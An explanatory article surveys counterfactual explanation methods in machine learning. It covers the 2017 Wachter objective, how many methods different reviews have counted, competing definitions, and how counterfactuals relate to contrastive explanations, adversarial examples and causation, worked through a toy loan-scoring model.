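# Surveys of counterfactual explanation methods: how many methods there are, what they are called and what is asked of them

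## What a counterfactual explanation is

A counterfactual explanation of a machine-learning model's decision is an altered version of the input for which the model would have decided differently, or the list of changes that produces that version. In the usual example, a bank's model refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 a year, and the explanation is that she would have got the loan if she had earned £45,000. She learns what would have had to be different about her, but nothing about how the model works inside. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gave this example and is still the usual reference point for new methods.

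### A loan model with three features

Most of the models in this literature are classifiers. A classifier is a program that learns from past examples to assign each case to one of a few classes, such as "approve" and "refuse". The items that describe a case, here income, debt and age, are called features. If every possible applicant is a point in a space with one axis per feature, the classifier divides that space into regions, and the surface between "refuse" and "approve" is the decision boundary. A counterfactual is a point on the other side of that boundary from the applicant.

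*Counterfactual explanations and how to find them* (Guidotti, 2022) classes counterfactuals as post-hoc local explanations. "Post-hoc" means that they explain a model that has already been trained, without simplifying the model itself. "Local" means that each explanation covers a single decision, not the model's behaviour as a whole.

A toy model makes this concrete. Suppose a bank computes, with money in thousands of dollars,

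score = income − 2 × debt + 0.5 × age

and approves anyone who scores 35 or more. An applicant has an income of 40, a debt of 15 and an age of 30. Her score is 40 − 30 + 15 = 25, so the bank refuses her. She is ten points short, and any one of these changes would make up the difference:

| Change | New score |
|---|---|
| Income up by 10, to 50 | 50 − 30 + 15 = 35 |
| Debt down by 5, to 10 | 40 − 20 + 15 = 35 |
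| Age up by 20, to 50 | 40 − 30 + 25 = 35 |

Verma, Dickerson and Hines, in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* (2020), call a counterfactual valid if the model puts it in the desired class, with no other requirement. An income of 45 is not valid, because it brings the score only to 30. An income of 90 is valid, and so is an income of 44 with a debt of 12. An age of 50 is also valid, although the applicant would have to wait twenty years for it. Validity rules out very little, so the bank still has to decide which of these three to tell her about.

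The toy model's formula is short enough that she could work out the answers herself. Real classifiers are rarely that simple, so somebody usually has to search for the counterfactual.

### From closest worlds to nearest inputs

The word "counterfactual" comes from philosophy, where it means a sentence about what would have happened if something else had been the case. A standard example is "If I had struck this match, it would have lit." Nobody struck the match, so no observation can directly show whether the sentence is true. Its truth also depends on unstated background facts, such as the match being dry and the room containing oxygen. Nelson Goodman pointed out in 1947 how hard it is to list these facts without circular reasoning.

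In 1973, David Lewis proposed judging a sentence such as "If I had struck the match, it would have lit" by comparing possible worlds, meaning complete ways things could have been. The sentence is true if, among the worlds where I strike the match, it lights in all those closest to the actual world. Lewis measured closeness by similarity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019), Robert Stalnaker and others developed closely related theories at about the same time, and critics have challenged the appeal to similarity ever since, asking in what respect the worlds must be similar.

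Wachter and colleagues applied the idea to models. In their definition, a counterfactual explanation states that the model returned a certain score because certain variables had certain values, and that it would have returned a different score if those variables had had other values and everything else had stayed the same. Ideally the values change as little as possible, so that the altered input corresponds to the closest world. They did not claim to have solved Lewis's problem of how to measure distance between worlds. They noted that philosophers had long disagreed about it, and they left the right measure for each application to future work.

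Wachter and colleagues' version is more modest than Lewis's because it makes claims only about the model, not about the world. In their example, someone trusts a person more for being a Capricorn. It may be true that they would have trusted the person less had the person been born in June, but we would learn nothing from this about whether star signs affect character. Similarly, "with a debt of 10 you would have been approved" can be true of the bank's model whether or not debt affects repayment. Wachter and colleagues therefore need no theory of how the variables cause one another, which they thought would be too hard to build and even harder to explain to a layperson. The drawback is that the explanation may mislead someone who treats it as a plan, since raising her income may require a new job that changes other things too. This problem is central to later work on recourse, a person's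 ability to get a better decision by her own actions.

Algorithms that alter an input until its class changes are older than the 2017 paper. Keane, Kenny and colleagues, in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (2021), trace them back to at least 2009, when Nugent and co-authors used "nearest unlike neighbours", the most similar cases in the data that had the other outcome. In 2014 David Martens and Foster Provost explained why a classifier had labelled a web page as adult content by finding words whose removal would change the label. Wachter and colleagues regarded this as the closest method to their own proposal, but it could only delete words and did not carry over easily to quantities such as income. Verma and colleagues point out that another line of work, inverse classification, has the same goal.

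The closest technical relatives of counterfactual explanations are adversarial perturbations, tiny changes to an image designed to make a classifier mislabel it. One algorithm, DeepFool, seeks the smallest such change, which Wachter and colleagues call a counterfactual by a different name. A change that a person can barely see may flip the classifier's answer, apparently because the altered image lies slightly outside the range of real images. Wachter and colleagues took this as a warning, writing that a search for the closest possible world has to ensure that the world is possible at least as much as that it is close.

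Verma and colleagues credit the 2017 paper with first proposing counterfactual explanations. This seems right about the name and the general formulation, but less so about the practice.

### The 2017 objective

Training a classifier means holding the data fixed and adjusting the model's internal weights until its outputs fit. Wachter and colleagues turn this around. They hold the weights fixed and adjust the input. The counterfactual is the solution of

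arg min over x′, max over λ, of λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant as she is and x′ the altered applicant. The model's output for the altered applicant is f(x′), and y′ is the output she wants, 35 in the loan example. The first bracket is the amount by which x′ misses the target. Squaring it makes misses in either direction count and gives large misses extra weight. The squared miss is 100 for the unaltered applicant and 25 with an income of 45. The second term, d(x, x′), is the distance between the two applicants, and much of the later disagreement is about how to measure it. The weight λ sets how much a miss counts compared with distance. "Arg min" means the x′ that makes the total smallest.

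The "max over λ" ensures that the best x′ hits the target. If x′ misses at all, raising λ increases the total without limit. If x′ hits the target, the first term is zero whatever λ is, and only the distance remains. The best x′ is therefore the nearest one that hits the target. Verma and colleagues start from that simpler statement, to minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′, and treat the version with λ as a way to put it in a form that standard optimisation software can handle.

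Since λ can't be taken to infinity in practice, one solves for x′ with a given λ, raises λ, solves again, and stops when the output is near enough to the target. Suppose that only the applicant's income may change, by an amount a, and that distance is simply a. The total is then λ(10 − a)² + a, which is smallest at a = 10 − 1/(2λ). The best raise is 5 when λ is 0.1, 9 when λ is 0.5, and 9.9 when λ is 5. Even a raise of 9.9 gives her a score of only 34.9, so the bank would still refuse her. The answer stays below 10 for any finite λ, so whoever runs the search has to check validity afterwards, even though the formula seems to guarantee it.

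With a complicated model, the search can also settle on a local minimum, a solution better than any nearby but not the best overall. Wachter and colleagues therefore start the search from several random points and keep the best result. They add that the other results can serve as alternative explanations.

They tried the method on two small neural networks. The first predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance-exam score. It had 941 weights, far too many to explain to a student. The search looked for the change that would bring each student's prediction to the average. Race was recorded as 0 or 1, but the search treated it like any other number and proposed values such as 0.3 and −0.4. They then ran the search once with race fixed at 0 and once with it fixed at 1, and kept the closer result. For one black student with an exam score of 28, the counterfactual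 changed the score to 33.5 and the student's race to white. For the white students, race did not change.

This is good evidence that the network's prediction for that student depended on race. But the authors note that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race played no part, because it picks out only some of the facts on which the decision depends. Two of the five students in the example were already above average, and their counterfactuals were lower exam scores, because the formula can be given any target, whether better or worse for the student.

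The second network estimated diabetes risk from eight variables for women of Pima heritage, and the target was a risk score of 0.5. Typical counterfactuals changed one or two measurements, for example setting the serum insulin level to 154.3, and brought the score to 0.51.

Before counterfactual explanations, the popular approach was to fit a simple model, often a straight line, to the classifier's behaviour around the case in question. Wachter and colleagues drew a wavy curve for a single variable and fitted lines to it over wider and narrower ranges. Some of the lines rose and others fell. Someone who wanted a score of −10 and trusted the line with the tightest fit would have moved to a point where the true score was 91.5, whereas the counterfactual search found a point that worked. Wachter and colleagues built the curve to make this problem visible, and they concede that the two kinds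 of explanation answer different questions. But a refused applicant usually wants to know whether a raise would be enough, and she can't reliably work that out from a slope.

### What the explanation is for

The other half of the 2017 paper is about the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data-protection law. Scholars were then arguing over whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Wachter and colleagues held that it gave no binding right, since the word "explanation" occurs only in a recital, part of the law's non-binding preamble. They proposed that organisations should offer counterfactuals anyway, to anyone who asked. A counterfactual reveals little about the model, so it puts trade secrets at less risk, and organisations don't have to make millions of parameters understandable.

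The Court of Justice of the EU has since ruled, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), that the GDPR does contain "a genuine right to an explanation". A mobile-phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The judges held that giving her the algorithm would not satisfy the right, but that a national court could find it sufficient to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. That is very nearly a description of a counterfactual explanation, though the judges offered it as one acceptable form and did not require it.

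Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time. Which of the three changes the bank should offer the refused applicant depends on which of these she is trying to do. If she wants a loan next year, the change in age is useless to her, and the choice between earning 10 more and owing 5 less depends on her circumstances. She can rely on either only if the bank still uses the same model when she reapplies. If the bank has recorded her debt wrongly, the debt counterfactual is the most useful because it shows her which entry to check. If she suspects that the bank holds her youth against her, the change in age is the one that gives her evidence.

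The objective returns whichever change is smallest under the chosen distance. But there is no natural way to weigh a thousand dollars against a year of life, so it does not settle what the bank should tell the applicant. Later researchers added requirements: that the counterfactual change few features, that it look like a real applicant, that the person be able to carry it out, or that she get several options instead of one. These requirements sometimes conflict.

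Each answer also tended to come with a new algorithm. Guidotti writes of an "explosion of proposals", and Keane and colleagues had found 100 methods by 2021. The papers that introduced these methods gave little help in choosing among them. According to Guidotti, they typically compared a new method with the one from 2017 and with variants of itself, and seldom with other new methods. From 2019 on, a series of reviews tried to collect the methods and compare them.

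## How many methods the reviews have counted

In 2020 Verma and colleagues reported 39 papers. In 2021 Keane and colleagues reported 100 methods, and two reviews from 2022 each contain a table with 60 rows. The numbers differ partly because the field was growing fast, but also because the reviewers searched in different ways and some counted papers while others counted algorithms.

### What each review counted

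André Artelt and Barbara Hammer's *On the computation of counterfactual explanations* (2019), the earliest of these reviews, is organised by type of classifier rather than by published algorithm. According to Guidotti, it takes widely used classifiers, such as logistic regression and decision trees, and uses the mathematics of each to work out how to find a counterfactual. For the toy loan model, the result is a formula. The score rises fastest if income, debt and age change in proportion to their weights, which are 1, −2 and 0.5. The refused applicant then gains her ten points from 1.9 more income, 3.8 less debt and about one more year of age. This is the nearest approved applicant if distance is measured in a straight line and a thousand dollars counts the same as a year. The same approach works for any linear score, though nobody would publish it as a new method.

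Verma and colleagues counted papers, starting with five that other people had recommended, including the 2017 paper by Wachter and colleagues, and following up their references. They then searched Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar for "counterfactual explanations", "recourse" and "inverse classification", covering the five years to 31 July 2020.

The second review's main table has 29 rows, one for each algorithm. A separate section covers ten papers introduced as proposing none, so the review's conclusion isn't quite right to describe all 39 papers as proposing algorithms. The ten include the first review, by Artelt and Hammer. They also include CRUDS, which generates counterfactuals with a neural network and is listed as a method in both of the 2022 tables. CRUDS learns from the data without consulting the classifier, so its counterfactuals may not lead to the decision the applicant wants,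 and perhaps this is why it has no row in the main table.

*A Survey of Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Barthe and colleagues, 2022) contains one of those tables, which it describes as an overview of "50+ technical papers". The table has 60 rows, each with a year and a month. Two rows cite different papers for the same method, C-CHVAE, so the table names 59 distinct methods. The oldest is Martens and Provost's word-deletion method from 2014, and the newest is from November 2020, although the journal published the review in December 2022.

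Keane and colleagues worked from a preprint of the same review, *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, which came out in October 2020. They counted 52 techniques in the preprint and the review by Verma and colleagues combined, then added 48 papers that neither had mentioned, to reach the figure of 100. They do not explain how they found the 48 papers.

Their bibliography tags each entry by type, which allows a partial check. About 86 entries are tagged as methods. Five of these are also tagged as not about counterfactuals, including LIME, a well-known technique of the older, simple-model kind. Three more are marked as duplicates, which leaves about 78. The shortfall doesn't show that 100 is wrong, because the bibliography omits at least four methods from the 2020 table by Verma and colleagues. But readers can't reconstruct the number from the paper.

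Guidotti's table also has 60 rows, made up of 59 published methods and a brute-force search that serves as a baseline. Both 2022 tables come to 59 by coincidence, as the two sets of methods are not identical.

*Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (Verma, Boonsanong and colleagues, 2024) is the successor to the 2020 review. It is 42 pages long, appeared in *ACM Computing Surveys*, and has six authors instead of three. The two titles are easy to confuse, but the figure of 39 comes from the 2020 review.

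| Review | Headline figure | Distinct methods in its own list |
|---|---|---|
| Verma and colleagues, 2020 | 39 papers | 29 |
| Keane and colleagues, 2021 | 100 methods | about 78, in an incomplete list |
| Karimi and colleagues, 2022 | "50+" papers, 60 rows | 59 |
| Guidotti, 2022 | 60 rows | 59 |

### Searching by keyword and by citation

Guidotti thought it "practically impossible" to review this literature systematically with keywords, because the field is young and its authors use too many different terms. He started from a core of highly cited conference papers, collected the papers they cite and the papers that cite them, and repeated the process with the papers he found. He then searched Google and Google Scholar with terms taken from the core papers. He kept papers published in journals or proceedings, as well as unpublished papers that had a fair number of citations or a well-documented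 software library.

The 29 algorithms in the table by Verma and colleagues give a rough test of his claim. Only 18 of their papers have one of the three search phrases in the title. Four others use the word "counterfactual" in a different phrase. The remaining seven titles don't use the word. One of them is *Synthesizing Action Sequences for Modifying Model Decisions*, and another includes the phrase "Actionable Feature Tweaking". Search engines also look at abstracts and full texts, so a keyword search would miss fewer than seven. But someone who searches for "counterfactual explanations" could still miss a paper about "feature tweaking".

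In 2021, Stepin and co-authors systematically reviewed both contrastive and counterfactual explanations. Guidotti credits them with a careful account of how they found their papers, which they then analysed with statistics and network diagrams, but he writes that the review doesn't produce a very detailed taxonomy. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of surveys, recommends the same review to advanced researchers, partly for its detailed taxonomy. Both descriptions are probably fair, since Stepin and co-authors concentrate on what researchers mean by the terms, whereas Guidotti wanted to know how each algorithm searches.

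Other people can repeat a systematic search and check the result, but it finds only papers that use the expected words. Following citations also picks up papers with unusual titles. However, it misses research groups that nobody in the core cites, and it is bad at finding new work, which has had no time to collect citations. It also depends on the starting papers, so a search that starts from papers about loan data will tend to stay close to loan data.

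These weaknesses can make a review miss many methods. The table by Karimi and colleagues lists 50 methods that appeared between August 2015 and July 2020, about the period that Verma and colleagues searched using both keywords and citations. Only 27 of the 50 have a row in Verma and colleagues' 2020 table, and two more are among its ten other papers. Some of the missing methods were arguably out of scope, such as one for recommender systems and one for survival models, which predict how long something will last, but most were not. Verma and colleagues describe their review as covering "all currently-proposed algorithms", though a footnote asks readers to write in about anything they had missed.

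### Merging the lists

The lists overlap, so their totals can't simply be added. Keane and colleagues avoided double counting by adding only papers that the two earlier reviews had not referenced. But combining their 48 additions with the 59 methods in the 2022 table by Karimi and colleagues would count some methods twice. That table grew after the preprint and alone lists more methods than the 52 that Keane and colleagues found in the two earlier reviews combined.

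The two 2022 tables together contain 72 different methods, matched by the papers they cite. They share 46, and each has 13 that the other lacks. Eight of the 13 found only in Guidotti's table are dated 2021, later than the newest entry in the other table. The 13 found only in Karimi and colleagues' table include methods for time series, survival models and recommender systems, which Guidotti mostly left out because he limited himself to classification.

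The 29 algorithms from 2020 add nothing to this count, since all of them are already in one table or the other. The bibliography of Keane and colleagues adds between two and three dozen methods, depending on how strictly one counts. A strict count would leave out several papers tagged as methods, including one on counterfactual fairness, a standard for judging whether a model treats people equally, and a DARPA report on evaluations. A lenient count would also include papers from 2003 to 2005 that explain a decision by pointing to a similar past case.

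The merged total is therefore about 100, so the figure Keane and colleagues gave looks about right for early 2021, despite the doubtful entries. The total doesn't independently confirm their figure, because roughly a third of the merged list comes from their own bibliography.

Matching the entries takes some work because the reviewers often had to invent names for methods that had none. The method that Karimi and colleagues list as "Weighted CFs" is "icace" in Guidotti's table, and their "Nearest Observable" is his "nnce". The dates also differ. The well-known method DiCE is dated May 2019 in one table and 2020 in the other because its preprint came out well before the conference. A method that uses prototypes, meaning typical examples of a class, appears under 2019, 2020 and 2021 in three different reviews. Comparing the lists by name and year would miss much of the overlap and give a total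 that is far too high.

### Papers, rows and algorithms

Keane and colleagues refer to their hundred items interchangeably as methods, techniques, algorithms, systems and "method-papers". The terms are often equivalent, since a typical paper in this field proposes and tests one algorithm, but exceptions are common enough to affect the totals.

A single row can cover two algorithms or several papers. Both 2022 tables have one row for LIME-C and SHAP-C, which one paper built from two different existing explanation techniques. The row for CEML, a software toolbox, cites three papers. C-CHVAE is one algorithm but has two rows. The second row cites a June 2020 paper that seems to be the C-CHVAE group's study of what happens to counterfactuals when several equally accurate models disagree. Verma and colleagues had listed that study among the papers with no new algorithm.

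Variants are harder to classify. SEDC is the word-deletion method from 2014, and SEDC-T applies the same idea to images. Karimi and colleagues and Guidotti both count these as two methods, which seems reasonable because deleting part of an image raises problems that deleting a word does not. But many papers take the 2017 objective and change only the distance or add one more penalty. If each of these counts as a new method, new methods are very easy to produce. The reviewers seem to count something as a method if it was published as one, which is an easy rule to apply.

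Reviewers also disagree about what belongs in the field. Karimi and colleagues list LowProFool, a technique for making adversarial perturbations of tabular data, as a recourse algorithm, while Guidotti cites it as an example of adversarial learning, which he considers a neighbouring field with a different goal. Guidotti lists a 1995 technique by Mark Craven for approximating a neural network with a decision tree. One can read counterfactuals off such a tree by looking for the nearest branch with the other outcome. Verma and colleagues mention this line of work only as a way to explain whole models.

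None of these choices is a mistake, and each affects only one or two entries. Together they could easily move a total of 100 by ten in either direction, so arguing over whether the right figure was 95 or 105 makes little sense.

### How fast the number grew

Keane and colleagues plotted the number of papers per year from 2016 to 2021, with separate curves for papers that propose methods, user studies, and preprints with "counterfactual explanation" in the abstract. They left out three early papers, from 2009 and 2014, and the count for 2021 was incomplete. They describe the area as expanding exponentially.

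The dates in the lists give a mixed picture of this:

| Year | Karimi and colleagues, table rows | Keane and colleagues, entries with the method tag |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 3 | 2 |
| 2018 | 6 | 9 |
| 2019 | 22 | 21 |
| 2020 | 26 (to November) | 40 |

The right-hand column roughly doubles each year after 2018, which is consistent with exponential growth. The left-hand column jumps in 2019 and then almost levels off. The difference is partly due to dating. Karimi and colleagues generally use the month when a preprint appeared, while Keane and colleagues often use the year of formal publication, which moves several methods from 2019 to 2020. Keane and colleagues also searched more widely. Any review is likely to miss some of the most recent work, so a curve may flatten in its final year only because the search ended.

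Both columns show a large surge in 2019, and more than half of the entries in each list appeared in 2019 and 2020. But two good years of data are not enough to tell exponential growth from a single jump to a higher level.

### Tables, images, text and everything else

The general reviews are mostly about tabular data, meaning records with named columns like the loan applicant's income, debt and age. Of the 59 methods in Guidotti's table, 39 work only on tabular data, six only on images and three only on text. The other 11 aren't limited to one type. Time series, such as heart traces or sensor readings, have no category of their own.

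Keane and colleagues cover a wider range of work, which accounts for much of what their list adds. Their bibliography contains three methods for time series, one for video, and work on agents that play Atari games. For such an agent, a counterfactual is an altered screen on which it would have chosen a different move. They also list more methods that use generative models, which are networks that learn to produce realistic new examples. These methods are particularly common for images.

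A low count for text or time series may reflect the reviewers' interests more than the amount of work that exists. The listed methods also don't all work on every kind of data. Most of the 59 methods in Guidotti's table expect a short row of numbers and categories, so someone who has to explain decisions about medical scans can't use them. A bank can use far more of them because its data often comes in that form.

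### Whether there are hundreds

The highest count of counterfactual methods up to 2022 is 100, and merging the lists gives about the same number. These counts don't support the claim, sometimes made, that there are hundreds. A search for papers that mention counterfactual explanations could return several hundred results, but these would include user studies, legal articles, reviews and second versions of the same paper. Even the set that Keane and colleagues selected by hand had 117 papers for its 100 methods.

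There are probably more than 200 methods by now. The lists show between 26 and 40 new methods for 2020. If researchers had kept adding 26 a year, the total would have passed 200 around the beginning of 2025. This extrapolation would be wrong if interest in the topic fell sharply after 2021. It also generously counts every published variant as a method.

The count would be much smaller if it included only distinct ideas. Keane and colleagues suggest that perhaps four ideas have driven all hundred methods: stay close to the original case, change the right features, stay within the range of realistic data, and build the counterfactual from real examples.

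## Competing names and definitions of a counterfactual explanation

The first of these four ideas is staying close to the original case. Reviewers disagree about whether closeness is part of the definition or only makes some explanations better than others. They also disagree about whether the explanation is the altered applicant or the list of changes, and about which related terms mean the same thing.

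### Any input, the nearest one or a list of differences

The loosest definition counts any input that gets a different decision from the model as a counterfactual, which is close to what Verma and colleagues call validity. For the refused loan applicant, this allows an age of 400, since the toy formula puts no limit on age. Karimi and colleagues discard inputs that look implausible given the training data, call everything left on the other side of the boundary a contrastive explanation, and keep the name "counterfactual explanation" for the nearest of these.

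Guidotti also includes closeness in his definition of a counterfactual explanation, which is an altered instance that receives a different decision and differs minimally from the original. He deliberately leaves "minimal" open because it may mean the fewest changed features in one application and the smallest total change in another. But he doesn't keep to this definition when he describes a counterfactual explainer as a function that returns valid examples, since a valid example only has to change the decision, and he lists minimality later as a separate desirable property. He also uses "counterfactual explanation" to mean the altered instance, the list of its differences from the original, or a set of altered instances.

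For the refused applicant, with an income of 40, a debt of 15 and an age of 30, the definitions give these results:

| Definition | Result |
|---|---|
| Any input with a different decision | Income 90, debt 15, age 30, among countless others |
| The nearest such input, by straight-line distance | Income 41.9, debt 11.2, age 31 |
| The nearest such input, adding up the changes | Income 40, debt 10, age 30 |
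| The list of differences for the row above | Debt 10 instead of 15 |

The list is a shorter way of writing the altered input, and it loses no information as long as the applicant knows what is in her own file. The choice between "any" and "nearest" matters more. If only the nearest input counts, a search that stops at a local minimum has found no counterfactual explanation, rather than a poor one. That is awkward for a review that compares methods by how close their results are. The looser definition seems more practical here because it makes closeness a matter of degree.

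Definitions also vary in whether a counterfactual must get a "different" decision or a "desired" one. These are the same for a bank that only approves or refuses, but not for a model with three classes. Guidotti requires a predefined outcome in his prose but only a different one in his formula. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, avoids the ambiguity by calling a counterfactual "targeted" if it gets one particular decision. He also distinguishes a counterfactual, which is the altered input, from a counterfactual explanation, which presents that input in a way a person can understand.

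### Contrastive explanations and other neighbours

The most troublesome rival name is "contrastive explanation". In philosophy and social science, a contrastive explanation answers a question of the form "Why P rather than Q?" Karimi and colleagues cite Tim Miller's survey of the social-science literature, which concluded that people who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind, though they often don't state it. For example, an applicant who asks why the bank refused her is asking why it refused her rather than approved her.

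Guidotti sees no practical difference between the terms "contrastive explanation" and "counterfactual explanation" when explaining models, because both kinds are meant to find what would have changed the decision. Stepin and co-authors (2021), in *A Survey of Contrastive and Counterfactual Explanation Generation Methods*, distinguish between contrastive explanations, which justify why the output is not different, and counterfactual ones, which show how it could be changed. In Guidotti's account of this distinction, a contrastive explanation identifies what separated a customer who got the loan from one who didn't, while a counterfactual one shows whether the same customer would have got it with a higher income.

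In the simplest case Guidotti is right. "The bank refused you because your debt is 15 and not 10" and "with a debt of 10 you would have been approved" give the applicant the same information. But suppose the bank compares her with a real customer it approved, who has an income of 60, a debt of 20 and an age of 40. He scores 60 − 40 + 20 = 40. He differs from her in all three features, and his debt is worse than hers. His income alone would bring her score to 45, whereas his age alone would bring it only to 30. The comparison is a valid contrast, but someone has to calculate the effects of these differences before she learns what would have changed her own result.

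There is a reason to keep two terms, though few people use them carefully. Karimi and colleagues complain that some researchers merge the terms and others deliberately separate them, which adds to the confusion. Their own review uses "counterfactual explanation" inconsistently, first for any answer to the question of what profile would have got the loan, and later only for the nearest one. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, use "counterfactual explanation", "contrastive explanation" and "recourse" interchangeably, and say that earlier work does too.

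In 2018, Amit Dhurandhar and co-authors introduced the terms "pertinent positives", for the features that are minimally sufficient for a decision, and "pertinent negatives", for the features whose absence is necessary for it. For a handwritten 3, the pertinent negatives might be the strokes that would close its two loops and turn it into an 8. Verma and colleagues relate only the pertinent negatives to counterfactual explanations, because adding what is absent changes the class. Pertinent positives explain what keeps the decision as it is. In the loan model, an income of 40 and a debt of 15 are together enough for a refusal at any age under 50, but knowing this does not show the applicant how to get the loan.

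A classifier assigns a class to an input, while "inverse classification" starts from the desired class and looks for a change to the input that would produce it. Guidotti traces the name to papers by Aggarwal and co-authors in 2010 and Lash and co-authors in 2017, and regards a counterfactual explainer as an inverse classifier of the model. Nobody seems to defend a distinction between inverse classification and counterfactual explanation, so the name matters mainly when searching for papers.

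Semifactuals are "even if" statements, such as "Even if you had earned 49, the bank would still have refused you", which is true because the score would have been 34. Aryal and Keane (2023), in *"Even if" Explanations*, describe them as a sub-type of counterfactual that cognitive scientists have studied more than AI researchers have. That is correct in the everyday sense of "counterfactual", since the applicant did not earn 49. But a semifactual leaves the decision unchanged, so it fails every definition in the table above and would score zero for validity. Research on semifactuals has continued, and *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) cites versions for agents trained by trial and error and for classifiers that decline to give an answer.

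### Whether adversarial examples are counterfactuals

Freiesleben uses a single formula, much like the 2017 objective, for finding both counterfactuals and adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a classifier. A program written for one task can therefore do the other, and the dispute is about whether the two differ in some way the formula leaves out.

Verma and colleagues and Guidotti distinguish counterfactual explanations from adversarial attacks by their purpose. An attacker typically wants a change that nobody notices, and often one that moves the input far past the decision boundary, so that the classifier makes its mistake with high confidence. Someone explaining a decision wants the recipient to notice and understand the change, which should preferably involve few features. Verma and colleagues concede that single-pixel attacks are an exception, since they are as sparse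 as any explanation.

Browne and Swift (2020) argue in *Semantics and explanation* that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent but differ in what their features mean. A loan applicant understands "debt", but the brightness of one pixel means nothing to a viewer, so the same procedure can explain a loan decision yet produce only meaningless speckle in a photograph. They conclude that satisfactory explanations of deep neural networks will require a way to interpret what the hidden layers represent.

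Freiesleben rejects purpose as a definition because it varies with the user. He imagines an applicant who gets a loan by claiming two more pets than she has, on a form that the bank doesn't check. If she had asked for a counterfactual to cheat, she would have wanted an inconspicuous change, just as an attacker does. He responds to Browne and Swift by noting that researchers have developed special attacks for tabular data, where features have clear meanings, and have produced meaningful counterfactuals for images without using higher-level concepts. The point about images is good, but the point about attacks is weaker, since the existence of special attacks doesn't show that ordinary counterfactual methods would have failed.

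His own criterion is misclassification. If an image classifier is always right, the nearest picture to a given 3 that it labels as something else might be a 9 that looks rather like a 3. That picture is a counterfactual but not an adversarial example, because it really is a 9 and the classifier labels it correctly. A perfect classifier therefore has counterfactuals but no adversarial examples, so the two can't be the same.

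This also explains why the same formula tends to produce explanations when applied to loan data and adversarial attacks when applied to images. Training images fill a tiny part of the space of possible images, and those of different classes lie far apart. A search for the nearest input with another label therefore usually ends between the classes, where the classifier has seen no examples and is often wrong. Tabular data has fewer features with simpler relations among them, and counterfactual methods often add constraints that keep the result near real cases.

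Freiesleben adds a second, lesser difference. A counterfactual must be the closest input that gets a different decision, while an adversarial example need only be close enough for the attacker. He requires the closest input because a more distant one may include changes that don't affect the decision. If the bank's altered version of the applicant had a debt of 10 and was also a man, the applicant might think her sex had counted against her, even though the model ignored it.

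Pawelczyk and colleagues say that Freiesleben treats adversarial examples as a subclass of counterfactuals. He does describe them as special cases in his discussion, but adds that they may lie further from the original input. Under his strict definitions, the two groups overlap, but neither contains the other.

Misclassification seems the right test for images, because people can look at a picture and say what it shows. It is much harder to apply to loan decisions, which most of this literature is about. The correct decision for the refused applicant with a debt of 10 presumably depends on whether she would have repaid, which nobody can check because she is hypothetical. Freiesleben accepts that an input with no true label can't be adversarial, so for many loan counterfactuals his test will either return "not adversarial" by default or give no usable answer.

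Pawelczyk and colleagues leave true labels aside and compare what the algorithms produce. They prove their main results for linear scores, or for complicated models that are roughly linear near the case in question. Call the weights w, the original score f(x) and the target score s. The 2017 method of Wachter and colleagues then changes the input by

(s − f(x)) / (λ + ‖w‖²) × w

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Here λ multiplies the distance, not the miss, so a small λ makes hitting the target more important. The DeepFool attack moves in the same direction, and on a linear score it needs a single step. In the loan model, ‖w‖² is 1 + 4 + 0.25 = 5.25 and the shortfall is 10. DeepFool would therefore return exactly the nearest applicant by straight-line distance. Pawelczyk and colleagues give a particular positive λ at which the two methods coincide, but this looks like a slip.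 Their formula makes the match exact only as λ shrinks to zero, and at the value they give, the applicant would end up with a score of 33.1.

They also compare C-CHVAE, a counterfactual method that uses a generative model to stay near realistic data, with an adversarial attack that does the same. The two have identical objectives if they use the same generative model and C-CHVAE is allowed to change every feature.

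Their experiments used records of incomes, criminal defendants and credit applicants, and measured how closely each pair of methods agreed when ranking features by how much to change them, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. For a neural network trained on the defendants' records, the 2017 method scored 0.97 with DeepFool but only 0.71 with the attack based on a generative model. C-CHVAE scored 1.00 with that attack and 0.65 with DeepFool. So agreement depended more on whether a method stays near realistic data than on whether its inventors called it an explanation or an attack.

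This is strong evidence that the calculations are nearly the same. It is weaker evidence about explanations in use, because the experiments let every feature change, including age and sex, to make the comparison fair. Guidotti, like Verma and colleagues, thinks that limits on which features may change help set counterfactual explanations apart. The results also don't bear on Freiesleben's criterion, because two methods can return the same applicant without anyone knowing whether the model is right about her.

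### The causal objection

Another complaint is that these explanations shouldn't be called "counterfactual" at all. David Lewis used counterfactuals to define causal dependence, so that one event depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second. Judea Pearl instead used causal relationships to define counterfactuals, through a structural causal model, which is a set of equations that describe how each variable is produced by others. Most methods do neither. For example, they change a debt from 15 to 10 and leave everything else alone, although a person's debt, income and age are connected.

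Chou, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed methods that work with any model and found that they had no basis in a formal theory of causation. In their view, the major algorithms produce spurious correlations instead of causes and effects, which can make the explanations wrong or biased.

The complaint that counterfactual explanations show only correlations is hard to accept as a claim about the model. Someone who changes one entry on the form, keeps the rest and runs the model again has done an experiment on the model, so the result is more than a correlation. Karimi and colleagues similarly argue that the inputs can be treated as causes of the prediction because they come before it and determine it. Changing one input at a time also fits Pearl's approach if the system being studied is only the bank's program,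 inside which debt does not depend on income. The complaint is stronger against methods that first fit a simpler model to the classifier, because the simpler model may be wrong, and Chou and colleagues do object to such approximations.

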